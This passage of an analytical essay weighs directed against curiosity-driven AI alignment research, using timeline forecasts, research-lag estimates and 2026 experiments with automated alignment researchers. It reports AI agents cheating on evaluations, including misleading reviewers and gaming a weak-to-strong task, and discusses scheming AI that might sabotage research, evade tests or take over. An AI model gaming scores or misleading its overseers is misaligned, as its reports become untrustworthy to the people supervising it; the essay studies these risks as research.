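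The explanation's origin gives some support to the case for undirected research. Social psychologists described diffusion of responsibility in 1968, while studying why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. They were not thinking about AI, and their idea proved useful to alignment 58 years later. But Srinivasan and colleagues applied it to alignment because they had a specific safety gap to explain and were looking for a mechanism.

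### Whether alignment is one target

People can agree on a list of problems and still want different things from the solutions. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, argue that "AI alignment" covers at least three ideals:

- Task reliability: a system does what its developers want on the tasks they give it.
- Social judiciousness: a system, in the setting where people actually use it, does not create or worsen harmful social trends.
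- Takeover avoidance: powerful future systems do not pursue outcomes that people would reject.

These can call for conflicting work. Making a model less prone to state falsehoods reduces misinformation, which is good for social judiciousness, but it also makes the model more competent, which someone worried about takeover may not want without other safeguards. Similarly, training a model not to write anything objectionable in its chain of thought improves its visible behaviour but may teach it to hide its intentions.

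Jha and colleagues accept that some work can serve more than one of the three ideals. Filtering training data, for example, may help with both social judiciousness and takeover avoidance, with little loss of task reliability. But they say they have found no published argument that the ideals are broadly complementary. They haven't shown that conflicts are common either, so one could still object that the ideals mostly agree in practice. One question they leave for future research is whether reducing falsehoods measurably increases a model's ability to scheme.

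Their argument supports the serendipity argument less than it might seem to, because having three possible targets is different from having none. A fund can specify which ideal it means, and *p* is then the chance that a project addresses something this ideal requires. A fund that never specifies one risks paying for projects that undo one another.

A smaller point in the same paper helps explain why targets are hard to define. "The system does only what we want" and "the system never does what we don't want" are logically equivalent. In practice, people check the first by looking at a fixed set of tasks, but checking the second would require considering every way the system could go wrong. Anthropic's tests failed at the second. Researchers may know exactly what they want from a model without knowing everything they need to rule out.

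Großmann goes further and argues that alignment is not well defined, solvable or sufficient for safety. Human values conflict and change, and AI may change them too, so the target changes, partly in response to attempts to meet it. Even with a fixed target, no general procedure can certify that every sufficiently complex system will meet it. Systems that each behave well can still do harm together, as the experiments with teams suggest.

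The claim about solvability is the most relevant to *p*, because nobody can choose the right route to something impossible. It relies on results in theoretical computer science. For example, checking even simple properties of a common kind of neural network is NP-complete, meaning no known method is fast in every case. For systems that can run arbitrary programs, some safety questions are undecidable, so no method can always answer them. Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results. They rule out a universal test, but developers don't need one, because they can choose to build systems that are easier to check. Engineers have been verifying particular programs for decades even though no procedure can verify all of them.

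Großmann's better argument is about scale: if a system fails once in a million uses and people use it ten million times a day, it fails ten times a day. This is a reason to limit the damage from failures as well as to prevent them, and researchers can aim at both. Großmann also concedes that narrow, well-specified alignment problems can have solutions. This is enough to support most directed projects, since they seldom promise to solve anything broader.

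### Whether alignment is still preparadigmatic

One alignment researcher has objected to how the field uses Kuhn's word "preparadigmatic". Kuhn wrote mostly about sciences such as physics, in which people wanted to discover something and could disagree completely about what counted as progress. Alignment researchers want to produce a particular thing, an advanced AI that is good for humanity. On this view, they largely agree about ends but are confused about means, so large engineering projects such as the Apollo programme are a better guide than physics. The researcher also expects theories of AI agents to look more like biology than physics, with a lot of detailed work left after people understand the general picture.

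Apollo is an awkward example because its engineers already had Newtonian mechanics, which the people in MIRI's Moon landing analogy lack. Which comparison fits alignment depends on whether the field lacks a basic theory, and neither can settle that. The paper by Jha and colleagues also makes the claim about ends look too strong, although most of the people they associate with takeover avoidance do seem to want roughly the same thing.

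Another commenter accepts Kuhn's account but thinks people draw the wrong lesson from it. The commenter argues that a paradigm wins by solving problems that rival camps already consider acute, so researchers in a young field should find and solve those problems. Researchers often feel that they should instead spend their time explaining their own way of seeing things. The commenter's advice is to aim research at specific problems, and it applies even if the field is preparadigmatic.

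By this standard, alignment has made some progress. Groups with different approaches now worry about reward hacking, about how people can oversee systems more capable than themselves, and about models that recognise when they are being tested. Agreement is much weaker across the wider field. Jha and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found that researchers in AI ethics and AI safety mostly cite their own side. Sharing a problem is also not enough for Kuhn, because somebody still has to solve it well enough to win the others over.

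Shah and Farquhar write that they are "fully in the midgame". Their team used to avoid working on current models' problems because these seemed poor analogies for future risks, and preferred conceptual approaches that might scale to superintelligence. It now does much more work on Gemini itself. They give three reasons for the change. Current models are probably similar enough to the future systems that will greatly speed up AI research for progress on them to carry over. Choices that developers make now may shape later systems. And if timelines are short, near-future versions of Gemini could be doing the research.

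By changing course, the team conceded that its earlier guess about the target was at least partly wrong. Its interpretability researchers also changed direction. Two years earlier they had concentrated on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into pieces that people can understand. After getting mostly negative results on practical tasks, they moved most of their effort elsewhere. Directed researchers do choose badly, but these ones found out within two years because they had practical tasks to check their work against.

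### Today's models and far more capable ones

The claim that nobody knows alignment's target is no longer convincing for today's models. Most of the failures of 2026 fell into categories that researchers had named years before, and Anthropic thinks that current training methods can probably fix the specific faults it found. Disputes about what alignment means also matter less here, because a model that breaks into a real company's systems falls short of all three of Jha and colleagues' ideals. A *p* of 0.7 or 0.8 seems reasonable for a sensible project on current models, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement. The main unknown is when and in what form a familiar problem will appear, and people are most likely to find that out by studying the models closely.

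There is much less evidence about systems far more capable than today's. Anthropic calls aligning them an unsolved technical challenge, and expects testing to get harder as models learn to recognise evaluations and act in ways too sophisticated to simulate. Shah and Farquhar say that tests able to catch a competent deceiver would be hugely important but look very intractable. Developers may also lose readable chains of thought if they switch to models that reason in another form.

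Researchers can still state parts of the problem precisely. One proposal for overseeing superhuman systems is debate, in which two AIs argue and a weaker judge decides. A known flaw is that a dishonest debater can split an easy question into many hard ones, so that the opponent can't tell which one hides the mistake. Google DeepMind's researchers have proposed a version in which the opponent assigns probabilities to the claims instead of picking one to attack. The dishonest debater must then say which probability is unreasonable, but its own obfuscation prevents this. The team has also proved that generally competent agents must learn models of the world, which bears on MIRI's question of what it means for a system to represent reality. People reached both of these fundamental questions by thinking about what alignment requires.

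Whether such work addresses what far more capable systems need depends largely on how much carries over from one generation to the next. Suppose a project has a 0.8 chance of addressing a real need of today's models, and its results matter for later systems only if they carry over. With the earlier threshold of 0.29, directed work is the better bet if the chance of carrying over is above about 36%. If directed research takes as long to become useful as undirected research, the threshold is 0.55 and the chance must be above about 69%. Shah and Farquhar call transfer to systems that accelerate AI research likely, but they don't claim the same for everything those systems might build. Somebody who expects a sharp break between those systems and what they build can reasonably think *p* is low for the systems that worry them most.

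## Whether basic research can pay off in time

A curiosity-driven result can be relevant to the right problem and still become useful too late. In the earlier examples, results took three years to become useful (*L*) and the deadline was five years away (*T*), so only results from the first two years could be used in time. There is some evidence on both quantities, but most of the evidence on lags comes from medicine, and people who seem to disagree about the deadline are often forecasting different events.

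### How long results take to become useful

Medical research is slow to pay off. In a 2008 paper, Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues studied treatments that very highly cited papers had claimed were effective. The median time from the first paper or patent on a treatment to the first of those highly cited papers was 24 years, and only about a quarter of the treatments took less than 14. Even these figures make basic research look better than it is, because they count only from when someone already had the treatment and exclude treatments that never reached patients.

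In 2017 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones used 4.8 million American patents to measure the distance between science and technology in citations. A paper that a patent cites is one step from technology, a paper that the first paper cites is two steps away, and so on. Of the research papers that had been cited at least once, 80% had a path to a patent, typically of two to four steps. So most science does feed into technology, but usually through other science. If each step took three years, a typical path would take 6 to 12 years. Computer science was among the fields closest to patents and mathematics among the furthest, so experiments on language models will probably become useful sooner than theorems about idealised agents.

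Within machine learning, the lag between a finding and its use in alignment research varies a lot. In 1996 the vision researchers Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a program to describe photographs using only a few active elements at a time, and found that the elements came to resemble cells in the visual cortex. Interpretability researchers applied the same idea to language models 27 years later, in 2023, using sparse autoencoders, with mixed success. The lag was much shorter for chain-of-thought prompting, which Google researchers described in January 2022 as a way to improve models' scores. By March 2025, OpenAI had reported using one model to read another's reasoning and catch it cheating.

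Training on human feedback was directed research, but it still took nearly five years to go from publication to default use. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, partly with safety in mind, and OpenAI made models trained this way the default for its customers in January 2022. This example counts against critics of the serendipity argument, whose case is much weaker if directed research is as slow as undirected research.

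Researchers can test and deploy ideas faster in software than in medicine. Testing an idea on a running model takes hours or days, whereas a drug trial has to last until patients recover or die. Nobody needs a licence to try a new monitoring method, and a company that likes it can apply it to every copy of a model at once. But these advantages don't shorten the time it takes somebody to notice that a result from another field is relevant.

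Most of the lag between a result and its use can be the wait for the technology it applies to. For most of the 27 years after Olshausen and Field's paper, there were no large language models to analyze. Teams of AI agents took even longer to appear after the idea of diffusion of responsibility was proposed in 1968. Language models already exist, so a new result about them may be put to use sooner than these examples suggest.

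The same cases suggest that when time is short, alignment researchers can benefit from curiosity faster by looking through results that curious people published decades ago. Most of the lag before those results become useful has already passed. But someone who searches old psychology journals for help with AI agents is doing directed research, and the search is a poor reason to fund *new* undirected work.

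### What forecasters are forecasting

Nobody forecasts *T* itself, and the milestones that people do forecast may be years apart.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts of when most of its own members would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. To meet the study's demanding definition, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost at most five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100, and the dates below assume that it happens.

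The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a much earlier milestone, the "Automated Coder". Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project explained in a later update that its dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Jurkovic's *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026) gives a date for superintelligence on the same assumption.

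| Who made the forecast, and when | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 (25% by 2039, 75% by 2065) |
| The same experts, spring 2026 | AI succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours | 2030 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, early 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
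| Jurkovic, November 2026 | Superintelligence, if nobody slows down | Perhaps early 2028 |

Jurkovic expects superintelligence sooner than Kokotajlo expects a lesser achievement, mainly because Jurkovic's forecast is newer. In November METR reported on how far AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, and many people brought their forecasts forward. Mowshowitz (2026) describes several of these changes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Many people remain sceptical.

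The expert panel answered before METR's report, and one of the panel's shorter-range forecasts already looks too slow. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. This one benchmark doesn't show that 2050 is wrong for AGI as the institute defines it. But 2050 is the wrong milestone for judging whether basic research has plenty of time, because a system could be dangerous long before it outperforms good professionals in every office job at a reasonable price.

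The Automated Coder may be closer to the real deadline. If AI systems do most of the research that produces their successors, developers need to trust those systems by then. Others may think a company can monitor such systems closely enough that alignment matters mainly later. So two people who agree on every date in the table could still disagree about *T*.

### Why the spread matters more than the median

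A forecaster's median also leaves out a lot of uncertainty. Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo thought that AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would most likely arrive in 2028, with a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to some point after 2050. Forecasts also move in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) notes that Kokotajlo and a colleague, Eli Lifland, moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026.

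One writer on timelines gives a median of 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years, for the arrival of AI that is doubling the speed of technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. The writer argues that everybody should have a distribution about this wide, because well-informed people disagree and the evidence probably won't settle the matter until it is too late to prepare.

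For undirected research, the spread of possible deadlines makes a big difference. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to be 2, 4, 5, 10 or 30 years away, so that the median is still five years. The table uses the same invented rates as before.

| Years to the deadline | Undirected research succeeds | Directed research succeeds if the target is right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% |
| 4 | 10% | 55% |
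| 5 | 18% | 63% |
| 10 | 50% | 86% |
| 30 | 93% | 99.8% |
| Average | 34% | 67% |

Using only the median deadline would put the chance that undirected research pays off in time at 18%, about half the average across all deadlines. The average is higher because long deadlines raise the chance a great deal, while short ones can't lower it below zero. Using the average, directed research has the better odds only if its researchers have more than a 0.51 chance of being right about the target, up from 0.29 using the median.

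That point supports the defenders' case but overstates it. If directed researchers make a new guess every five years, the required chance drops to about 0.35.

Basic research that will be useful in the 2030s has to start before anybody knows whether there will be time for it. More than four-fifths of undirected research's average chance of success comes from the two longest deadlines, so a fund might consider spending everything on directed work for five years and starting undirected research only if advanced AI has not yet arrived. That delay would cut undirected research's chance of success from 50% to 18% if the deadline is 10 years away, though it would do little harm if the deadline is 30 years away, because the chance would still be 89%.

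### Work that more people cannot speed up

The hit formula depends only on the quantity of research, so it implies that a fund with half the time can compensate with enough extra money, but extra money can't always make up for lost time in research.

One alignment theorist illustrates this with a problem that needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into pieces that each take one person five years and can be done in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them.

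Two hundred people working for five years also supply 1,000 person-years, but they fail because they can finish all the parallel work but only a fifth of each long piece. With 26 years left, four people who start on the long pieces now will finish with a year to spare. If other researchers then bring advanced AI two years closer, the four run out of time and everyone fails, even if those researchers completed all 900 person-years of parallel work along the way. The theorist uses this to reject a common defence of work that advances capabilities, which is that it advances alignment even more.

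The theorist thinks that observing the behaviour of existing models is mostly parallel work, while finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is mostly serial. Fields often build on slightly bad concepts until a new generation knows them well enough to replace them. If alignment needs several rounds of this, many brilliant newcomers in the last five years can't make up for a late start.

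Critics of the illustration answered that its examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, while engineering can go enormously faster when more engineers join, as it has in wartime. The theorist replied that this works only once somebody knows how to solve the problem in principle. Another answer was that people may not need a complete theory. If they can align each generation of AI well enough to get its help with the next, their practical skill at alignment might stay ahead of AI capabilities. Planning is also difficult because nobody knows in advance which parts of the work must be done serially, and people may find out only by doing some of the parallel work.

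The serial argument supports early theoretical work, but it also creates problems for defenders of basic research. If alignment needs 25 years of consecutive thought and AI arrives in five, the theorists fail along with everyone else. A fund can affect the outcome only if the serial part takes less time or AI arrives later. The four people in the illustration also know which piece they are working on, so they aren't exploring without a goal.

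### When different kinds of work are worth most

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord described five ways the value of work depends on when people do it. The first, nearsightedness, is a reason to wait. People see distant problems poorly, so early researchers may choose the wrong risk or approach, or do by hand what later tools would make easy. Ord thought specific research in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

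The other four are reasons to start early:

- Course setting: a change of direction is worth more the sooner it comes.
- Self-improvement: a skill that somebody learns early is useful for longer.
- Growth: early recruiting, fundraising or investment can multiply the effort available later.
- Serial depth: some work needs a long succession of stages.

Nearsightedness supports the serendipity argument because it is another way of saying that *p* is low. Serial depth also supports it, to the extent that it favours early basic research, but Ord was least certain about this factor, and the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most. Self-improvement supports the version of the argument about training, in which future alignment researchers first become excellent at something else. Course setting supports research that tries to find the target, and critics can accept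 such research as directed. Growth favours neither side because a fund can recruit people for either kind of work.

All of these factors change as the deadline approaches. When Ord wrote, the median estimate in a survey of experts was 2040 for roughly human-level AI, so Ord assumed that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years off. At that distance it made sense to recruit people and find a direction first, and to leave most research on specific risks until later. Anyone who now expects the deadline within five years has reached that later stage. They can see the problem more clearly, but have little time left to benefit from a new skill or a larger community. A community that grows by 10% to 25% a year becomes 7 to 87 times as large in twenty years, but only 1.6 to 3 times as large in five.

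Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from a nonprofit, disputes the view that a fund unsure of the deadline should act as if it were short. The usual argument for that view is that few people are prepared for an early arrival and the danger would be greater, so each contribution would matter more. The note compares how much good an effort would do in worlds where AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each world is.

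With more time, a movement can grow and understand its problem better. Forethought adds that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well, and that how well it would go depends partly on when AI research is automated. If that happens in 2027, a few people might use the sudden change to seize power. If it happens in 2045, authoritarian governments may have more influence. Two researchers at Forethought each estimated the value of a future without an AI takeover, and their estimates were 29% and 54% higher for 2035 than for 2027. On those numbers, cutting the risk of AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world is worth as much as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

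These estimates are fragile, and Forethought says it could easily have ranked the dates differently on another day. It concludes only that efforts to prevent takeover probably matter most if the deadline is 2 to 10 years away. It thinks people who can do useful research immediately should focus on the short end of that range, and funders on the long end, because spending large sums well takes time. An alignment fund that agrees has some reason to pay for research with a lag of five or even eight years, but no reason to pay for research with the lags typical of medicine.

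One AI safety researcher who took the opposing view thought there was a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, but argued that most people should focus on short timelines anyway. The researcher reasoned that work planned for an early deadline usually remains useful if the deadline turns out to be late, while slow work is often worthless if the deadline turns out to be early. That is true of slow basic research, but it is less certain that work planned for an early deadline would remain useful, because methods that suit today's models may not suit their successors.

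### Moving the deadline

AI developers and governments can change the deadline *T*, which the discussion so far has treated as given. Someone who thinks alignment needs slow, deep research can therefore argue for more time instead of giving up on the research.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, now accepts part of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable but wants to slow down. Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later models more capable, and Amodei suggests the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

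*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate what such measures would achieve. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model of AI progress to estimate how long the waiting period would delay superintelligence.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
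|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months later (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months later (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days later |

The estimates for the waits assume that companies keep to them throughout the period of rapid progress. In Lifland's model, the six-week pretraining delay adds a median of only two or three days before dangerous capabilities arrive, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. These effects are small because a company holding back one model can carry on with the rest of its research. Gould and Bostock point out that during the wait it uses its previous model, which is only slightly worse.

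Delays of this size barely help basic research. In the earlier example with five years left, an extra 126 days would raise undirected research's chance of success from 18% to 21%. With two years left and a three-year lag, the chance would stay at zero.

In July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. With thirteen years left, undirected research's chance of paying off in time rises to 63%, and directed researchers need a 68% chance of having the right target to beat it. Critics who say there is no time for curiosity, and who also campaign for a long pause, would therefore weaken their own objection if their campaign succeeded.

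No company can gain that much time alone. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If American companies together gave up a full year's lead, the 18% would become 26%. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small will take many years of slowdown, which probably requires an agreement with China. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. Until governments have such tools and agree to use them, a fund that pays for research with a ten-year lag is betting that advanced AI will take longer than many forecasters now expect.

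## Whether AI can finish research that people leave incomplete

Research that people can't finish before the deadline may still be useful if AI systems can finish it. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nesov (2025) gives this as a reason to keep working on subjects that would otherwise take decades.

### Unfinished research as instructions for AI

Nesov's argument has five steps:

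1. AI systems will come to do alignment research, first as assistants and then more independently.
2. Somebody has to choose what these systems work on, and people can hand over only the research directions that they can describe.
3. Work that people do now adds to what they can describe. Even a hopelessly incomplete agenda can go into a prompt, the written instructions for an AI, and people can direct the AI better if they already understand the subject fairly well.
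4. With fewer such agendas, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what is worth doing.
5. Partial progress is therefore valuable even in research that has no hope of becoming practical for decades through human effort.

The argument doesn't require any real chance that timelines are long. Nesov applies it mainly to agent foundations and decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose), because interpretability may well be useful sooner anyway.

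If Nesov is right, AI shortens the lag *L*, and a deadline does less damage to slow research. But this doesn't raise the hit rate *q*. If an AI finishes a randomly chosen piece of curiosity-driven research, the result usually won't help with alignment. Nesov's examples mostly avoid this problem because people took up those subjects with alignment in mind.

The argument may even increase the need for a theory of change. In a comment on Nesov's post, Jurkovic pointed out that the research will help only if AI systems take it up, and that the leaders of AI companies may decide whether they do. Researchers would therefore need credibility and a widely accepted theory of change, or "all the work will likely have been for nothing".

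John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that company leaders will hardly matter. If even one leading company keeps selling access to its best models, outsiders can use them for whatever research they like. On his view, researchers then have to convince only themselves, which suits curious people much better. Others doubted that this access would last or be enough. Companies might keep most of their computing power for their own research, or stop selling models that are too useful to hackers. If progress accelerates, a model 90 days behind the best might also be far less capable.

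Another commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory is better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines still make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. Work on theory takes time away from monitoring today's models and from policy. Current theory may also be wrong, in which case AI systems that start from it could entrench its mistakes. And theorists have a motive to believe an argument that their work still matters. Nobody in the thread replied to the estimate.

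Ten is a plausible figure for slow research without help from AI. In the earlier model with a four-year lag, moving the deadline from thirty years to five cuts undirected research's chance of success from 93% to about 10%. Nesov argues that AI will shorten the lag, so the size of the loss depends on what AI can do.

### What AI has finished so far

Mathematics provides the best evidence for Nesov's view. Mathematicians have left thousands of problems unsolved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people who relied heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859.

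In October OpenAI released results on 372 of the about 4,000 problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these results were full solutions and another 27% covered special cases. Most of the 372 were general proofs, and only 21% were counterexamples. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. An AI could finish in hours a problem that somebody had posed decades earlier with no idea how to solve it.

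A solved problem may not have a practical use right away. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical implications of the 372 results, but had no doubt that some would follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas. People could also leave that understanding to AI. If they don't, the time they need to absorb a result becomes a larger part of the lag before it is used.

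AI systems have also done alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model trains a stronger one, much as people may one day have to train systems more capable than themselves. Scores run from 0, where the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, to 1, where it reaches its full potential. Two human researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude then worked for five days, 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

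Their best method also worked on new mathematics tasks (0.94) and, less well, on coding tasks (0.47), but it brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a full-sized commercial model. Anthropic had chosen a problem with a single objective measure of success, and warned that most alignment problems don't have one.

A larger experiment tested something close to Nesov's claim. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five automated researchers reduce ten faults in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Each team had up to 48 hours to propose training methods and see how they scored on several tests. 28 people with experience in AI safety also spent up to eight hours each on an idea for one of seven faults. The best AI method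 beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the people had only one attempt, while the AI figure was the best of roughly 150.

Chen and colleagues then started 30 new runs from the half-finished human ideas, telling the AI to try each idea faithfully before changing it, and compared them with 30 runs in which the AI chose its own direction. The two groups did about equally well. The human ideas didn't help, but they also didn't entrench mistakes, which Charbel-Raphaël had feared they might.

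This weakens Nesov's argument less than it seems to, because the AIs had all read a survey of earlier human work. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the AI's share of the possible improvement fell from 29% to 21%, although they tried this only once. 98% of the AI's methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach, which built on a 2023 paper. Existing research evidently influences what AI systems pursue, as Nesov expected, but it may also narrow their search. In Anthropic's experiment, giving each copy of Claude a different but vague starting point helped a lot, whereas Chen and colleagues found no benefit from giving the members of a team different human ideas.

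### Deciding what the problem is

In all these cases, people had chosen beforehand how to measure success. Even in mathematics, someone has to decide what the question is. Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, some of them ambiguous, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each (Quanta Magazine, 2026). A computer can check every step of a formal proof, as it did for 42% of OpenAI's results, but this doesn't establish that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant.

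In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith separates three kinds of work by how people judge it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a score improved. In normal science, they use experiments and mathematics to test less precise claims. In conceptual research, which includes much of philosophy, they mostly have to think about whether an argument is right, and they have often failed to agree. A lot of alignment research resembles normal science, so Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating it. Conceptual work will be harder to automate, but AI systems could then run experiments on how to evaluate it.

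A commenter objected that conceptual progress is essential to normal science too, and gave an example from biology. Some sources list the time nerve cells take to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals as about 1 millisecond, and others list it as 10. Repeating the measurements would only confirm both numbers. According to the commenter, the shorter time is how long the chemical takes to leave the gap between cells, mostly by drifting away. To discover this, somebody has to ask whether the experiment measures what the experimenters think it does.

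Carlsmith answered that this takes conceptual thinking, but that experimenters can test the explanation once somebody suggests it. The commenter replied that people can check an AI's claim that a paper is missing something, but not its claim that nothing is missing.

This is probably the more serious difficulty for alignment, because researchers there depend on proxy tasks, which can mislead them.

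There is some direct evidence that people are still needed here. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied people and AI agents creating benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. People still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. Creating a benchmark means deciding what other researchers will try to improve, so it is closer to choosing a target than anything in the other two experiments.

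If alignment's target is still unknown, the most important part of the work is clarifying the question, which is where AI has so far shown the least ability. People who are good at this therefore have a reason to do it now. There is less reason to fund curiosity that never produces a clear question.

### How faster research changes the odds

Suppose that AI makes research ten times faster in the last of five years. The five years then contain 14 research-years (years of work at the old pace), four from the ordinary years and ten from the fast one. The table applies the invented rates from earlier and shows how good a guess about the target directed researchers need for their work to have a better chance than undirected work.

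| What AI speeds up in the fifth year | Undirected research succeeds | Directed research succeeds if the target is right | Directed research wins if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 63% | 0.29 |
| Directed research only | 18% | 94% | 0.19 |
| Directed research, and finishing the undirected work that people began in the first four years | 33% | 94% | 0.35 |
| Both kinds of research completely | 67% | 94% | 0.71 |

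The third row is closest to Nesov's argument. AI finishes the undirected work from the third and fourth years, which would otherwise have come too late, and this nearly doubles the chance of success. The much larger gain in the last row comes from new undirected research that AI starts and finishes in the fifth year. That gain supports letting AI systems explore later, but it gives little reason to pay people to explore now.

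The last row also assumes that everything between a discovery and its use becomes ten times faster, including tests and the decision to adopt it. If a result still took three calendar years to become useful, the chance would stay at 18%, however many discoveries AI made in the final year. Some waiting is hard to avoid. A commenter on Nesov's post gave the example of ageing research, which needs data about people over many years. In alignment, Chen and colleagues note that some failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days, so researchers would need many long runs to study them.

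Directed researchers could use the extra time to change their minds about the target. If they made a new, independent guess every five research-years, the threshold in the last row would fall from 0.71 to about 0.51.

The same AI systems could also bring the deadline closer. If they sped up AI development so much that the deadline came three months into the fifth year, there would be 6.5 research-years instead of 14. If they sped up both kinds of research, undirected research would then succeed 30% of the time, directed research with the right target would succeed 73% of the time, and the threshold would be 0.41. This is a realistic worry because AI may speed up capabilities work more than alignment work, since capabilities are easier to measure.

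In the evidence from 2026, AI has greatly sped up both mathematics that people pursued out of curiosity and alignment work on faults that tests can measure. It has done much less for directed researchers who are trying to work out what alignment requires. The rows therefore don't separate directed from undirected research. How much AI helps seems to depend more on whether a question has a checkable answer than on why somebody asked it. For undirected research as a whole, an outcome between the second and third rows seems more likely than the last row, because a lucky result still helps only if somebody sees its relevance to alignment and uses it.

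### Whether people can trust the results

An AI that does alignment research must itself be aligned well enough to do it honestly. One commenter rejected Nesov's whole argument partly for this reason, saying that the AI people want as an assistant is "misaligned and not trustworthy".

Carlsmith thinks this circularity is less of a problem than it sounds. The first goal is to build an AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best people, which he calls an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). This should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, and it could help with the remaining work. People could stay in control, because they could still supervise and judge its research. But a scheming AI might sabotage that research or hold back its best ideas. Carlsmith sees three ways around this: scheming might not arise, people might detect and prevent it, or they might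 get good work out of a scheming AI anyway, though he considers this last option quite scary.

Current systems already cheat in less dramatic ways. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the AI resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. In Anthropic's experiment, one AI found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the strong model to ignore its teacher and choose that answer. The researchers caught these cases, but they had clear rules and a score they understood.

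An honest AI doing alignment research could also mislead people. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that alignment involves many tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Choosing which research to pursue is one of them. If developers train an AI on human approval of such work, its remaining mistakes will tend to be the kind that people miss. In other sciences, researchers correct mistakes by trying again, but a mistaken belief that a powerful system is safe could lead to catastrophe before anyone discovers the mistake.

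A large amount of research may not help much. Suppose ten papers each give evidence that a new model is safe, and each has a 1 in 5 chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about 1 in 10 million. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 1 in 5 chance of being false, the chance that all ten mislead is at least 1 in 5. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written papers to share more such weaknesses than human-written papers do, because copies of the same model have the same training.

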